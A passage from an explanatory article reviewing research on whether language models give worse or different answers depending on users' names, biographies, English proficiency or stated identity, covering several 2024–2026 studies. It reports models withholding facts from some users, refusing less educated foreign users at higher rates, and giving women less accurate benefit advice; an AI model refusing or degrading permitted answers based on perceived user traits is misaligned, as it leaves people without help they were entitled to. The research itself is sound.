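Few people describe themselves in a paragraph before asking a science question. The researchers' best argument for the design is that ChatGPT's memory feature stores facts about users and draws on them in later conversations. They also cite an experiment by Wang, Ho and Koyejo in which ChatGPT users entered test prompts in their own accounts. That experiment also found that models did worse when they had personal information, but it did not compare groups of users.

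The biographies are probably more extreme than what a memory feature would store. The preprint acknowledges that the generated ones are caricatures, which "may exaggerate results". The published version reports that real and generated biographies produced no systematic differences in the results, but the real ones all described PhD students because the researchers could not find suitable biographies of less educated people. The largest gaps therefore all come from biographies that GPT-4 wrote or adapted.

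### Prompts by native and non-native speakers

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024), in *Native Design Bias*, used people's own wording instead. They showed 124 native and non-native English speakers a task and the desired answer, and had them write a prompt that should produce that answer. After removing invalid prompts, they had 12,519 from ten tasks, including multiple-choice questions, sentiment analysis and paraphrasing.

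The differences were small and did not all favour native speakers. On tasks with an objectively correct answer, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time for native speakers and 93% for non-native ones, and the gaps for the other four models were no larger. When inferring ratings from food reviews, GPT-4o did better for non-native speakers, at 84% compared with 77%. Models often overestimated how positive native speakers meant their reviews to be.

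In the writing tasks, non-native speakers also got model output that was closer to the reference text. This is weak evidence of better quality, because the reference was the same model's answer to the original prompt, and non-native speakers stayed closer to the original sentence when paraphrasing.

The researchers then added an instruction to respond as if talking to a native or a non-native speaker, sometimes misstating which the user was. The table shows how this affected Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on the objective tasks.

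| Who wrote the prompt | No label | Labelled native | Labelled non-native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 87% | 88% | 63% |
| Non-native speaker | 87% | 87% | 63% |

The label lowered Sonnet's score by about 24 points regardless of who wrote the prompt, while the writing made almost no difference. The label barely affected GPT-4o. Part of Sonnet's drop came from answering in Spanish, French or Indonesian, although nobody had told it the person's native language. The automatic scoring required the model to follow the instructions, so it may have counted some correct answers in other languages as wrong.

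These results probably understate the difficulties of people with weak English. Participants needed at least a high school or university level of English, and the researchers discarded prompts from people who had misunderstood the task.

### Names in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI could test ordinary requests because it has access to them. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) generated new replies to 1.1 million opening messages from ChatGPT conversations, varying the first name in the user's stored information. The names were typical of women or men, and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. GPT-4o rated the replies.

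OpenAI's study found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's replies, including their accuracy and clarity. But GPT-4o rated the replies without an answer key, so it could have missed mistakes that it would make itself. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies, changing only the name from a man's to a woman's lowered Claude's accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 2 points.

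The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes. The request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece" could refer to early childhood education or to electrical and computer engineering. Suggesting teaching projects to Ashley and engineering projects to Anthony would fit a stereotype, but a single pair like this could arise by chance. So they subtracted the rate of pairs that reverse the stereotype. If a is the share of replies to women that suggest teaching, and b is the share for men, the net rate is

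a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b.

If a is 50% and b is 10%, 45% of pairs fit the stereotype and 5% reverse it, for a net rate of 40%. If both are 50%, the net rate is zero. A small change in wording can remove these effects. ChatGPT's replies to the real request differed between the two names, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request.

In random English conversations, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for all six models tested. Rates were higher on open-ended tasks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories. The newer models averaged less than 1% on every task.

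People also rated public conversations to check GPT-4o's ratings. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly for gender stereotypes (0.86), but less for stereotypes about Asian people (0.75), Black people (0.67) and Hispanic people (0.34). The low rate for gender stereotypes is therefore better supported than the results for race.

Eloundou and colleagues also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, and found that gender stereotypes were 3 to 12 times less common afterwards. This doesn't rule out Poole-Dayan and colleagues' suspicion about preference tuning, because the same training could reduce stereotypes and still make a model more likely to withhold facts from some users.

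### Why a staged test finds larger gaps

A 26-point gap in a biography study and no gap in a name study can both be correct, because the studies tested different models and traits, and a paragraph about village life is a much stronger signal than a first name. OpenAI's name study did not vary education or English proficiency. It also replayed the same messages for every name, so it could not detect differences caused by how people write or what they ask about.

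The prompts also handled personal information differently. For custom instructions, where users describe themselves, OpenAI told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and to mention it only when directly related. Poole-Dayan and colleagues deliberately gave no guidance on whether to consider the biography. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when ChatGPT got the user's name from memory rather than from custom instructions, so the way a product presents the information may affect the result.

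An average over ordinary use also includes many conversations in which the trait never appears. ChatGPT, for example, had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. If a biography like those in the MIT study lowers accuracy by 15 points, and 2% of conversations reveal as much about the user, average accuracy falls by only 0.3 points, but accuracy in the affected conversations falls by 15. A staged test estimates the harm when the trait is revealed, and a study of ordinary traffic also reflects how often that happens.

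### Tests on newer models

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations from PRISM and added a fixed final question about a medical symptom, a legal right, a government benefit, a politically charged fact or a starting salary. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B had to answer yes or no, or name a salary.

In some areas, answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, although gender did not affect eligibility. They were also less likely to advise older people to see a doctor about the same symptoms. A physician had checked that the right advice for these symptoms did not depend on demographics.

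Most of these differences were small. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For gender and ethnicity, the average shifts on yes-or-no questions were about 0.1 or less in log odds, which would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52.5% at most. Kearney and colleagues asked each question in thousands of conversations, so even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, so those answers were unusually easy to change.

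The study measured the consistency of answers, not their correctness, so it doesn't show which group got more wrong answers. Some differences may come from what people had discussed rather than how they wrote. Many of PRISM's conversations were about values or controversial subjects, and a few users may have stated their identity outright. The analysis accounted for the type of conversation but not its exact subject.

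Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (a different team from Community Alignment's), also tested stated identities, but used only a short statement such as "I am a senior citizen". Across 18 identities, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on TruthfulQA varied by up to 3.8 points. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, and used three other benchmarks. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, scores for the different identities differed from their mean by less than one point on average. The largest average difference was 4.5 points, for gpt-oss-20B on a hard general-knowledge test.

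The identities did not seem to change Llama's internal information about which answers were true. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish true from false answers 86 to 87% of the time for every identity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the identity affects which answer the model gives. But any extra sentence might change some answers, and a control such as "I am left-handed" would show how much of the variation is specific to social groups.

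*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on writing tasks. A language model translated real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of proficiency, and another rated the replies. Improving one aspect of the prompt by one level on a four-level scale raised the reply's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Going from the lowest level to the highest would therefore add 0.12 to 0.42 points, while using a model ten times as large would add about 0.21.

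The prompts in that comparison differed in more than their English, so language alone may not explain the seemingly substantial gap. Content, meaning how relevant and developed the ideas were, had one of the strongest effects. The lowest content level called for vague or insufficient ideas, so a worse reply may simply reflect a less informative request. The judge's ratings also correlated only moderately with people's (0.55).

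The gaps persist in newer open models, though most are much smaller than Claude 3 Opus's. None of these three studies tested a Claude model, so they don't show whether Claude's high refusal rate for less educated foreign users has disappeared.

Many people can also choose whether to write in English, and English-only tests don't measure how that choice affects the answers. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026), an LLM judge rated answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. The judge was probably not just biased against Hindi, because English answers translated into Hindi scored better than Hindi answers translated into English. Someone with weak English could therefore get a worse answer by switching to their own language.

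### Useful adaptation and lower quality

Some differences between answers are harmless or helpful. A British user may prefer "flat" where an American would say "apartment". In an early experiment reported in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT adapted only slightly to the speaker, supplying the American word 93% of the time when told the speaker was American and 91% when told the speaker was British.

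Simpler wording is also useful if the facts stay the same and the user has given some reason to want it. Someone who mentions that she is learning English may welcome short sentences, but a first name isn't a reason to simplify. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4o rated replies to women's names as simpler slightly more often than replies to men's names (52.1% to 47.9%). People agreed with GPT-4o only 58% of the time about which of two replies was simpler, so users might not notice this difference.

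The same adaptation can help with one task and harm another. Zhou and colleagues found that models did not copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes, but did write less organised text when prompts were poorly organised, and used a more limited vocabulary when the prompt's vocabulary was limited. Plain vocabulary may make an explanation easier to follow, but in a cover letter it fails to give users the fluent English they wanted help with.

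Zhang and colleagues propose separating content from style. Their system first checks whether each personal detail affects the correct answer, as age may for a medical question. It removes irrelevant details and answers the remaining question. It can then adjust the style to suit the user, but keeps the original answer if the adjustment changes the meaning. Answering without the irrelevant details reduced the variation between identities by 77% on average. Telling the models to ignore identity was less reliable and increased the variation by 32% on a test of whether they refuse harmful requests.

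To tell adaptation from lower quality, researchers could check each reply against a list of the facts and warnings a good answer needs, written before they see any replies. If a model explains a drug interaction to one user in technical terms and to another in everyday words, both replies pass as long as they include the warning. A reply fails if it leaves out the warning or declines to answer because the subject seems too difficult for the user.
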